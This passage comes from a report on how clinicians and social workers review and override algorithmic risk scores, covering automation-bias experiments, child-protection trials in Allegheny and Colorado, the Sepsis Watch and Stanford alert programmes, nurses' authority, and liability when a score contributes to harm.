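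The independent review could collect the missing evidence before the law changes. Two assessors could separately interview the same older people, which would show how much the level depends on the interviewer. A panel of clinicians could then decide what each person needs without seeing the algorithm's result. The difference between the panel's decisions and the algorithm's results would estimate the algorithm's error. Following the same people for a year would show whether the panel had been right.

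## When staff can overrule a score, do they improve on it?

Australia's Ombudsman recommends restoring the right of staff to overrule an algorithm. This improves decisions only if staff can tell which results are wrong. Suppose software produces 1,000 results, of which 800 are right, and staff overturn 60 of the 200 wrong results but also 80 of the right ones. That leaves 780 right results, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

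These staff are not guessing. They overturn 30% of the wrong results and only 10% of the right ones, so they are three times as likely to overturn a result if it is wrong. They still lower accuracy, because there are four times as many right results as wrong ones. Overriding raises accuracy only when

c/w > a/(1 − a)

If the software is right 80% of the time, staff improve its accuracy only if the share of wrong results they overturn is more than 4 times the share of right results they overturn. If it is right 95% of the time, the first share has to be more than 19 times the second. Staff who improve on a mediocre score could therefore make a good one worse, even if their judgement is the same in both cases.

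Accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight, though they are rarely equally harmful. Suppose the 60 corrections were patients the score had wrongly rated as safe, and the 80 new mistakes were unnecessary visits to patients who were fine. A hospital willing to accept nine false alarms for each case found should welcome that result. If the 80 mistakes were instead dismissed warnings about patients in danger, accuracy would still be 78%, but some of those patients might die. This risk supports NEWS2's stricter rule for doing less than the score requires.

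### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it by planting errors in the advice they give to clinicians. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. They were randomly assigned to receive either sound suggestions or suggestions with serious clinical errors.

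About 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Neither the course nor the freedom to ignore the advice fully protected these physicians. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

An experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses is closer to the work of responding to early warning scores. The participants monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each was to need urgent care. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* reports that accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but inaccurate ones made it much worse. The researchers, Morey, Rayo and Woods, argue in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* that what matters is how well people and software perform together.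 Because only 12 participants were licensed nurses, the experiment is weak evidence about experienced staff.

A study by Dratsch and colleagues allows a comparison of radiologists by experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 28 were correct and 12 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the reported rates to that mix.

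| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. By this rough calculation, only the very experienced radiologists did better than the advice, and only slightly. The other two groups accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones. But real products may be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and the radiologists' decisions did not affect any patient.

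Explaining a biased model's results to clinicians did not make them significantly more accurate than showing the results alone, according to a 2023 study in *JAMA* by Jabbour and colleagues. Vendors often suggest explanations as a safeguard, because a clinician who sees why a model reached its result should be able to spot a bad reason. In the study, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute breathing failure in written cases. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model came with an X-ray highlighting the areas that influenced its result, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

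One reason may be that checking an explanation itself takes effort and expertise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, notes that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals whose diagnoses were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

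Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases with or without a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Written cases favour software because someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include, but the physicians with the model still had access to better answers than they gave.

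Experiments may overstate automation bias because a wrong answer in them has no consequences. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments. Notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from notes by doctors who did not, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that doctors would catch an error, since doctors who agreed with mostly sound assessments would also write much the same notes as they would without help.

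### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study wrong scores in real decisions. Causing such errors deliberately would have been unethical. The county's call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a screener could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

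The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of its inputs, often by entering zero where a family had a record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with those the model should have produced. Screeners followed mandatory labels less often when the label was wrong, but they still investigated 57% of those cases, compared with 66% of all cases with a mandatory label.

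Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. When the score was too high, they made little allowance for the error except in the top band. Human review therefore did more to protect children whose risk the fault had understated than to help families whose risk it had overstated.

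These figures do not prove that screeners recognised faulty scores. A screener who ignored the score and read the family's records would have produced much the same pattern, because families with more in their records would still have seemed more worrying. But screeners did not ignore the score altogether. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% of comparable cases before, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They seem to have combined the score with what they already knew.

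The comparison is also limited because it counts a score as wrong only if it differed from the model's intended output, which could itself be a poor guide to a child's safety. The investigators' later decisions offer some independent support for the screeners. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, those whose score had been too low were opened for services more than half the time, compared with 15% of the others.

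De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they could open the original records, where the data were still correct, and had heard the call themselves. The screeners had also learned the job before the score existed. It is an open question whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

A trial in a large Colorado county tested whether a similar tool improved children's lives. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whose families were reported to child protection services between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers listened to each allegation, looked up the family's history and had to decide unanimously whether to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a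 child would enter foster care within two years. For the other families, the same screen showed no score.

Teams did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The county had trained them not to decide by the score alone. The model did not take the new allegation into account, so a child with no history could have a low score even when the caller clearly alleged sexual abuse, which state law required the county to investigate.

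The researchers measured harm by linking the children to statewide hospital records. Children in families assigned to the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 43% fewer to 2% more, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the index.

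One unplanned comparison strengthens the case that the score made the difference. For 11% of the children in the group with scores, the team tried to look at the score but a temporary fault prevented it. Those children fared about the same as the group without scores. However, the trial found no significant change in new reports to the county or removals from home. The trial was also part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who had developed the tool with colleagues.

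Teams with the score achieved these results by investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed well. They did not do this by investigating more families with high scores. The number of investigations stayed about the same, and the share of families investigated hardly varied with the score in either group. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new in the allegation. The gains were greatest in complicated cases, which fits that explanation.

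The arithmetic at the start of this section assumes that the software makes a recommendation and staff accept or reject it. The Colorado score came with no recommendation about whether to investigate. A high score could mean that the county already had an open case with the family or had visited recently, in which case another investigation might add little. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving staff a score as one piece of information, but weaker evidence for letting them overturn a recommendation.

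The trial also did not directly test whether the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, because letting software decide cases was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated this comparison in two ways and concluded that staff with the score would probably have done better than a rule based on the score. These estimates depend on assumptions about families whom nobody investigated, whereas the comparison of teams with and without the score rests on random assignment.

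### Whose results staff overrule

Overrides can make decisions less fair even if the score treats everyone alike. Suppose a score underestimates the needs of 100 patients who speak the nurses' language and 100 who do not. If nurses correct 40 of the mistakes in the first group, because those patients can explain what is wrong, but only 20 in the second, their overrides create a gap that was not in the score. A hospital would miss this gap if it tested only its software for bias.

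De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence from American courts that overrides can differ by race. In Kentucky, where judges receive risk scores to help them decide whom to release before trial, judges departed from low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for White ones. The researchers found no comparable problem in Allegheny County. Screeners there investigated more of the highest-scoring cases after the county introduced its tool, and the rise was slightly larger for White children.

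In Colorado, the score may have narrowed a racial gap in investigations. Without it, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With it, the rates were about equal. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the size of this change is very uncertain. Estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills had reported a highly significant combined result in earlier versions of the paper, until they found an error in how they had used their statistical software.

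### Why overrides are hard to grade

Managers usually cannot tell whether an override was right, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If a doctor overrules a low score and sends a patient to intensive care, and the patient recovers, the doctor may have saved a life or used a bed unnecessarily. If a child protection team decides not to visit a family, the county may never learn what an investigator would have found. In Colorado, families whom the county did not investigate often did not know that anyone had reported them.

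Even when the outcome is visible, a high success rate can mislead. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's alerts are correct. A nurse who dismissed alerts by tossing a coin would be right in about 90% of the dismissals, because most alerts are false. A nurse with good judgement might be right in 98%. Over 50 dismissals, that is a difference of four patients, which a busy ward could easily miss or put down to luck.

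Blame makes the record harder to interpret, because a nurse's decision to dismiss an alert is visible in the notes if the patient then dies, while a decision to follow a wrongly low score looks normal. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Patel, a hospital doctor, describes colleagues who hesitated because they were uncomfortable overriding the system, not because they doubted their own judgement. He has also seen doctors start antibiotics because of an alert in patients with no clear signs of infection. This is one doctor's experience, but hospitals that examine only overrides could well encourage the same behaviour.

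Researchers can work around the missing outcome for groups of patients, but not for individuals. The Colorado trial did this by hiding the score at random and measuring outcomes with hospital records, which existed for children whether or not the county investigated them. Foster care would have been a poor measure of success because the decision to investigate affects whether the county removes a child. A similar hospital trial would measure the value of giving staff a score. To test whether staff should be able to overrule it, the hospital would also need a group of patients for whom the score was binding, which would often be unethical.

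A cheaper method, suggested for Australia's independent review, is to have clinicians assess people without seeing the algorithm's result. Doing this for a random sample of cases would show whether overrides usually bring decisions closer to an independent clinician's opinion, though that clinician may overlook the same things as the one who overrode the score.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

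Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, is a critic of policies that call for people to supervise algorithms, largely because it is hard to prove that overrides help. He examined 41 of these policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Such legal duties, which a later section discusses, often assume that a person who can reject a result will catch the bad ones. Green argues that the evidence shows people are mostly unable to do this.

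He also argues that such rules can do harm by making a flawed tool seem acceptable. An agency that could not justify letting software decide who gets care can adopt the same software by having a member of staff approve each result. The right to override may protect the agency more than the people it serves. If the tool causes harm, the agency can blame the member of staff for not stopping it, even though managers and the vendor made the choices that led to the error.

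Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation complacency* that a medical tool sold as decision support can in practice replace the clinician's decision if no clinician could assess the reasons for its recommendation in the time available.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed form of oversight works, and then to submit that case to public review. He does not conclude that algorithms should run without people.

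It is reasonable to accept his demand for evidence but dispute how discouraging the evidence is. In Allegheny County, staff compensated for many of the scores that a fault had made too low. In Colorado, children appeared to do better even though teams were free to depart from the score. Much of the discouraging evidence comes from experiments in which participants had only a written case and the computer's advice, whereas the child protection workers could consult other records and, in Colorado, discuss the case with colleagues. Letting staff override scores also offers some protection against unforeseen faults that testing before adoption may not reveal.

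Waiting for proof can also do harm. The decisions that staff make without a score are often untested too, and the gap in investigations of low-scoring Black children in Colorado was greatest when teams had no score. If the tool did reduce injuries, withholding it would have left some children worse off. These are reasons to run a trial, as the Colorado county did, but they don't justify installing a tool and assuming that staff will catch its errors, which Green rightly criticises.

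### What reviewers need

Whether staff have enough time is the easiest condition to check. If a nurse has to review 60 results in a shift and a proper review takes five minutes, the work takes five hours. A hospital that allows one hour has in effect decided that the nurse will accept most results without a proper review. Janhonen and colleagues list time pressure and workload among the causes of complacency, and warn that verification tasks can become tiring and feel like rubber-stamping. A hospital with little staff time may do better to have staff review fewer results, but properly.

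The reviewer also needs information that the software did not use. A nurse who can see only the score and the data behind it can improve on the score only by weighing those data better than the model does. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that sends a patient home for physiotherapy without data showing that the home is up several flights of stairs. Someone who has asked the patient about the building can correct that mistake without knowing anything about algorithms.

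It may help if staff form their own opinion before they see the score. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports experiments on matching faces, cites preliminary evidence that people follow wrong advice less often when it comes as a second opinion. This could suit an assessor who interviews people at home, but it suits early warning alerts less well, because an alert is useful when nobody was thinking about the patient. A hospital could still ask the nurse to assess the patient at the bedside before opening the details of the prediction.

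Staff have authority to overrule a score if their decision takes effect and they can make it without serious consequences for themselves. They can have this discretion even when a formal rule restricts overrides. In Allegheny, a supervisor had to approve some overrides, but screeners still left about a third of the "mandatory" cases uninvestigated. Staff can also lose discretion without any formal restriction, through a target such as the one STAT reported at naviHealth or through the penalties for overriding that some nurses report, which the next section covers.

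Finally, staff need feedback, because they are poor judges of their own automation bias. Janhonen and colleagues cite a randomised study from 2023 in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI help were associated with misleading advice. When interviewed, the clinicians denied that the advice had misled them. Asking staff whether they feel able to question a score therefore cannot replace checking what they do when a score is wrong.

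Brodkin, another hospital doctor, points out in his reply to Patel in The Hospitalist that software makes some of this checking easier, because alerts record when a possible problem came up. The record needs to include the results that staff accepted as well as those they rejected. In the example with 1,000 results, 220 final decisions were wrong, and 140 of those were software errors that staff had accepted. A manager who reviewed only the overrides would find just the other 80 and might conclude that staff should overrule the software less.

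## How do scores change the standing of nurses, doctors and managers?

A record of who followed or dismissed an alert helps a hospital check its software, but it also gives managers a new way to judge staff. Scores also change relations between nurses and doctors at the bedside. A nurse can point to a high score when a doctor doubts there is a problem, and a doctor can point to a low one when he or she thinks the nurse's concern is unfounded. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from studies in which researchers observed staff at work and interviewed them. Such studies can show how a score changed working relationships in a particular hospital, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

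### Sepsis Watch: nurses who phone doctors

Sepsis Watch is a machine-learning system that a team at Duke University built to find emergency patients who have sepsis or may soon develop it. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff at Duke's hospital use it. The software calculates each patient's risk every hour and sends the result to an iPad held by a nurse from the rapid response team. Patients whose risk is above the cut-off appear in red, and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black. The nurse phones the emergency doctor responsible for each of these patients. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs sepsis treatment, the nurse uses the iPad to check that staff complete every step of it.

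The team chose phone calls because front-line staff had cancelled 86% of the pop-up warnings from an earlier system. That system produced more than 100 warnings a day for some patients.

Doctors usually decide whom to assess for sepsis, and nurses carry out the plan. The calls reversed this direction of authority, with a nurse who had not seen the patient prompting a doctor who might have just left the bedside. PS News (2023) calls this a challenge to deeply ingrained power relations. But the doctor still made the decision. Duke did not allow the nurse to diagnose or treat sepsis, or to clear a patient from the list without a call, even if the warning looked like a mistake based on the record.

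Much of what is known about the effect on staff comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation from before the launch. She later expanded the research to 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, and published the full account with Elizabeth Anne Watkins in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a report for Data & Society, an American research institute. Philanthropic funders, not Duke, paid for this work. However, Elish also co-wrote the paper by Sendak and colleagues, who built the system, and Duke licensed the model to a company in 2019.

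One physician told Elish that, before the system started, many of her colleagues feared for their autonomy, and that it was better to talk to them about "predictive analytics" than about machine learning. Royer (2020), in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, adds that managers saw the emergency department as the main place to diagnose sepsis, but the emergency doctors did not consider it a priority there. The doctors also complained that the system restricted their professional discretion.

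Managers had their own reason to care about sepsis treatment, because American hospitals must report how often they complete a set of treatment steps for sepsis to the federal agency that runs Medicare, which publishes its assessments of the hospitals. Duke's team based its definition of success on that measure. A nurse who called a doctor was therefore passing on the hospital's priorities as well as a warning about a patient. A doctor who objected to those priorities could easily be curt with the nurse but had little influence over the federal agency.

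### The work that made the calls acceptable

The nurses had little to persuade doctors with. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, an article in WIRED, reports that doctors sometimes reacted with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the software rated a patient high-risk, Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid response nurses, had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm". The model's scores came without explanations. Its positive predictive value at the cut-off for red was 20%, so a nurse could expect to make about four unnecessary calls for every call about a patient who was developing sepsis.

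The nurses found ways to make the calls more welcome. They began to read the patient's record before phoning, a step the designers had not planned, so that they could describe the patient's whole condition and answer questions. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* reports that the nurses also used what they knew of the team's schedules, and got a sense of doctors' moods by asking how they were. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", which means mending working relationships that a new technology has disrupted. In their view, hospitals often overlook and undervalue it.

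Duke recognised part of this effort. It created a full-time post to work with front-line staff, and a committee of department leaders met every month to review the system. A month after the launch, the committee changed a handful of procedures in response to feedback from the nurses. But the nurses' preparation would be easy to miss in a count of calls. A nurse who spent ten minutes reading the record would look slower than one who only read out the risk category, though a doctor would probably take the first nurse more seriously.

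Sendak and colleagues emphasise that the nurses became experts at assessing sepsis from a distance, while Royer emphasises the extra responsibilities they took on. Both accounts fit the evidence. The nurses gained influence over which patients doctors thought about, but they had no power to insist, so they had to rely on tact.

Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that Sepsis Watch had improved care dramatically. The researchers also wondered whether the nurses' calls had improved care by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds, regardless of what the software contributed. If these reminders were the main cause, the nurses deserve much of the credit, and a simpler score might have worked nearly as well.

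### Stanford: a duty to talk

The Stanford programme was designed to strengthen the nurse's position by sending an alert to a patient's nurse and doctor together and asking them to meet. In *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows*, Li, Smith and colleagues (2022) trace this aim to interviews held before the programme, in which nurses, therapists and other staff often said they did not feel able to act when they disagreed with a doctor about a patient's risk.

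The designers responded by requiring the nurse and doctor to meet whether or not either believed the prediction. A nurse no longer had to convince the doctor that a patient was in danger before the doctor would discuss it. Li and colleagues call the score a "dispassionate mediator". It could serve as one despite its modest accuracy because a false alert usually led to no more than a short conversation.

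Stanford's system helped nurses in two ways that Duke's did not. It sent the doctor the same alert, so the unwelcome news did not come only from the nurse. It also showed how much each measurement had contributed to the score, so the nurse could point to those measurements when the doctor asked about the alert.

Of the 52 nurses on the first pilot unit, 30 answered a survey. Nearly all of them felt that the programme added value to patient care, and about 90% said it had changed how they looked after patients. Charge nurses rearranged assignments when they expected a flagged patient to get worse, and bedside nurses visited flagged patients more often or assessed them more thoroughly. They could do these things without a doctor's permission, so the alerts may have given them more independence as well as more influence. The survey is weak evidence of how all the nurses felt, because those who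 disliked the programme may not have replied and the people who ran the survey had also designed the programme.

Doctors were less engaged. Half of the trainee doctors surveyed said they responded to an alert by contacting or meeting the nurse, and half said they took no action themselves. But 64% said the nurse had contacted them, so nurses probably initiated many of the meetings. The most common reason for not following the procedure was that the doctor had just seen the patient (30%). Only 14% cited disagreement with the score.

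Nurses consistently documented the meetings, while doctors rarely did. Stanford aimed for a documented meeting for half of the flagged patients. If a unit fell short, its nurses might have seemed careless even if the doctors had not turned up.

A second Stanford pilot flagged patients at high risk of dying within a year so staff could ask them about their goals and wishes. Occupational therapists had wanted to take part in these conversations but seldom had. In the pilot, any trained member of the team could start one, although only doctors discussed the prognosis. Someone other than a doctor contributed to 42% of the completed conversations. Stanford could have given therapists this role without software, but Li and colleagues believe the flag was crucial because it got the whole team to focus on the same patients.

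### When the score is low

A score can also count against a worried nurse, as nurses told Langkjaer and colleagues. This could be a serious problem at a hospital like Stanford, where the Epic index misses most patients who deteriorate. If doctors come to expect an alert whenever something is wrong, a nurse worried about one of the missed patients may be in a weaker position than before the software arrived. Li and colleagues recognised that the index could not replace staff's usual ways of finding patients in trouble, but they did not report whether doctors had become less responsive to concerns raised without an alert.

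Hospitals can reduce the risk by treating a nurse's concern as enough reason to call for help, as the NEWS2 rules do. CONCERN goes further by counting a worried nurse's extra visits and notes towards the score. But a nurse whose worry rests on a single conversation with the patient may not make any extra visits or notes for the score to count.

### Do nurses' responses change what doctors do?

The Duke and Stanford studies suggest that an alert has more effect when a nurse raises it with the doctor. In *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025) worked with University Hospitals in Cleveland, Ohio, to study how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect doctors' compliance with the care process.

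A nurse's influence on how a doctor responds is difficult to estimate convincingly, because it has to be separated from how ill the patient looked. Nurses are likely to respond fastest when a patient looks very ill, and doctors are likely to treat that patient quickly anyway. Prompt nurses and compliant doctors would then appear together in the records even if neither influenced the other.

If a nurse's response to an alert strongly affects whether a doctor completes the steps of sepsis care on time, managers who grade doctors on that care are partly grading their nurses. A doctor on a ward with too few nurses could get a poor grade for delays that began before anyone told him about the alert.

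### Automatic prompts or specialist nurses

Two English hospitals organised their responses to a similar kind of alert differently. In *Dismembering organisation*, Bailey, Pierides and colleagues (2020) studied how the hospitals introduced software to detect acute kidney injury, or sudden damage to the kidneys. The software looks for a change in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The researchers spent 37 days observing staff and meetings, 28 of those days at one hospital, and interviewed 49 people.

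The hospital with the better computer systems linked the software to its electronic records, which prompted ward staff to confirm the diagnosis and then work through a list of actions, such as a urine test within 24 hours. The other hospital employed two specialist nurses, who checked every result, told the wards about genuine cases and helped staff to respond. Bailey and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this hospital used the national algorithm or its own, but they say it accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cases.

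The difference in authority was clearest when the software had no earlier blood test for comparison. A specialist nurse could decide whether to search for one, or help the ward arrange urgent treatment without it. At the hospital with automatic prompts, nobody had that job. Staff were supposed to identify these cases at twice-daily safety meetings, but wards often struggled to find someone with the time and expertise to lead them.

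Automatic prompts also let managers check whether staff had met each deadline, because the software recorded when it detected each case. Cases the software missed had no such record, and finding them depended on someone who knew the patient well. A ward could therefore prove that it had followed the prompts, but had much less evidence of noticing patients the software had overlooked.

Bailey and colleagues favour the arrangement with specialist nurses because it allowed human judgement before an alert reached the ward. They compared how the hospitals organised the work and did not show that patients did better. Their account of the specialist nurses also relies heavily on the nurses themselves and others involved in the programme. A hospital would have to weigh the benefits against the cost of two salaries and the risk that ward staff would learn less about kidney injury if specialists always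 handled it.

### Nurses who feel unable to refuse

Other nurses say that scores reduce their authority. In 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a nurse at a Californian hospital who received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She believed the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can cause similar blood results. She needed a doctor's approval to override it and feared discipline if she was mistaken, so she followed it.

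The nurses at Duke also needed a doctor to clear an alert, but a phone call was enough. The Californian nurse believed that she risked her job record by disagreeing, while she risked little by obeying. Her account shows how a threat of discipline can discourage overrides that a hospital's rules permit, but not how many nurses face such a threat.

In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, 40% of nurses whose workplaces automatically predict outcomes, complications or discharge needs said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). Among all respondents, 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

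The 40% figure is hard to interpret because a nurse who cannot change a score may still be free to act against it, as with NEWS2. The survey would be stronger evidence of lost authority if it had covered what happened when nurses disagreed with a score. The union also has a stake in the result. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, it is among the most forceful labour critics of AI in its members' workplaces, though it accepts that AI could help them.

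The union's Californian affiliate took this criticism to Kaiser Permanente in April 2024, when nurses demonstrated in San Francisco against what they called untested AI. Kaiser replied that AI does not replace human assessment. Both accounts could be accurate, because Kaiser's reply is about who makes the decision, while a nurse may be more concerned about who has to justify it afterwards.

Wells and Park (2026) argue in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for mistakes. They cite the union's announcement of its survey and a magazine article for this claim, so the report does not independently confirm the union's findings. The institute is openly critical of the AI industry, and its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes its health research as "action-oriented".

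Wells and Park held focus groups with nurses and opened their report with Susan, a fictional nurse whose story combines real nurses' experiences. She spends a week looking for someone who can override the software that sets her shifts. Later, a remote nurse whose name she never learns sends her to check on a patient at risk of falling. If hospitals work like this, ward managers have lost authority too, because a nurse could once have asked one of them to change her shift.

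A composite character does not show how many nurses had each experience. The report also has limited relevance to early warning scores because it leaves out scores with fixed points, such as the Modified Early Warning Score, and its detailed case studies cover scheduling, patient monitoring and record-keeping.

### What would protect an override?

According to HIT Consultant, the American Nurses Association wants nurses to have final authority in all care decisions. It also considers software that nurses cannot understand incompatible with professional accountability. Sepsis Watch would fail that standard, although it gave some nurses new influence. Doctors would also dispute nurses' final authority if it covered diagnosis, which Duke expressly reserved for doctors. The association can set expectations for the profession, but its position alone does not stop a hospital from disciplining a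 nurse.

A law or union contract could give nurses the right to override software, but only if it specifically addresses overrides. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that bars software from using the title of nurse. This may prevent patients from being misled, but it doesn't give nurses the right to reject what software recommends.

An unlimited right to dismiss alerts would be hard to defend, because some dismissed warnings will be correct. NEWS2 offers a model, since a nurse must consult someone senior before doing less than the score requires. A similar rule in the Californian case could still have required the nurse to speak to a doctor. A hospital adopting such a rule would also need to promise not to punish a nurse for a reasonable disagreement that later proves wrong.

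Such a promise would also have to cover the time before the doctor answers. If a nurse thinks an automatic order for fluids could harm a patient with heart failure, she needs to be able to hold the order while she calls. Otherwise she may have to give the fluids before the doctor hears the objection she has a right to make.

### Who receives, who dismisses and who is audited

The hospitals in these studies differed in three arrangements that affect the standing of staff more directly than the type of software does.

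| Hospital | Who received the warning | Who could dismiss it | What managers could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke (Sendak and colleagues) | Rapid response nurse | Emergency doctor, after a call | Completion of sepsis treatment |
| Stanford (Li and colleagues) | Patient's nurse and doctor | Nurse and doctor, who could judge a full meeting unnecessary | Documented meetings |
| English hospital with automatic prompts (Bailey and colleagues) | Ward staff | Ward staff, by rejecting the diagnosis | Deadlines after each detected case |
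| English hospital with specialist nurses (Bailey and colleagues) | Specialist nurses | Specialist nurses | The nurses' checks and follow-up |

Receiving a warning first gives a nurse influence, because she can decide how to present it and what to add. But if she cannot dismiss warnings, she has to pass on some that she does not believe, and each one may reduce the doctor's trust in her. The specialist nurses in England could filter out false alarms before contacting a ward, so a call from them reflected their judgement as well as the software's output. This probably made the call easier to take seriously.

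Nurses have less freedom to dismiss a warning if managers count every dismissal as a failure. Suppose a hospital lets nurses override any sepsis alert but ranks its wards each month by the percentage of alerts that lead to treatment. On one ward, 100 patients trigger alerts and 20 of them have sepsis. If the nurses correctly dismiss 60 false alarms and the other 40 patients are treated, the ward scores 40%. A ward that treats all 100 scores 100%, though 80 of them do not need the treatment. Nurses will learn from the ranking that the hospital prefers the second ward, even if no manager threatens them.

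A fairer audit would cover both the alerts and some patients who deteriorated without triggering one. It would also examine whether the doctor answered the call and whether the ward had enough staff to respond. A nurse could then get credit for a justified override or for worrying about a patient the software had not flagged, and managers would have to account for delays that their staffing decisions had caused.

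## Who answers when a score contributes to harm?

Hospital managers can judge staff by how they respond to alerts. If a patient comes to harm, courts and regulators may also judge those responses, and may examine the earlier decisions of the hospital and the vendor. Few courts have ruled on such cases. For a 2024 article, Mello and Guha searched for American decisions about injuries involving software and found only about 50. Lawyers therefore rely mostly on the general rules on negligence and defective products.

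### A low score and a missed decline

In a hypothetical case, a man is on a surgical ward in a hospital that uses a commercial machine-learning risk score. Hospital policy lets nurses check patients in the lowest band every eight hours overnight. At 10 pm his score is low. He tells the nurse that the pain in his abdomen is getting worse, but she leaves his next check at 6 am. He dies of an infection, and one of her colleagues finds him at 5 am.

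To win a negligence claim, his family must show that someone who owed him a duty of care fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused his death. A claim against the vendor may instead rest on product liability, which concerns whether the product was defective.

| Against | What the family could claim | What it must prove | Where proof is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse | She relied on the score and ignored his pain | A competent nurse would have checked sooner or called a doctor, and this would probably have saved him | She followed hospital policy, and nobody took readings after 10 pm |
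| The hospital | It is responsible for the nurse's mistake, and it set an unsafe interval or never tested the score | A reasonable hospital would have acted differently, and this would probably have saved him | There is no agreed standard for testing a score |
| The vendor | The score was defective, or the vendor did not warn of its limits | The defect or missing warning changed his care and led to his death | The formula is secret, every score misses some patients, and the nurse made her own decision |

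The policy helps the nurse, because following an accepted protocol is evidence of reasonable care. In England, clinicians are generally not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have done the same and had a logical basis for it. But a low score is a weak excuse for ignoring worsening pain. Even under the NEWS2 rules, staff should escalate when they are worried about a patient who scores low.

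An English family would normally claim against the NHS trust, which is liable for its employees' negligence, so the nurse would be unlikely to pay damages herself. She could still face a disciplinary process or an investigation by her professional regulator. In the United States, patients more often sue doctors by name.

The family may have a better case against the hospital for its own decisions. The hospital chose the eight-hour interval, which is longer than NEWS2 allows for any patient who scores at least 1. If the hospital never tested the score on its own patients, the family could point out that most American hospitals with predictive models report testing at least some of those models. But those reports do not establish what a reasonable test would have been.

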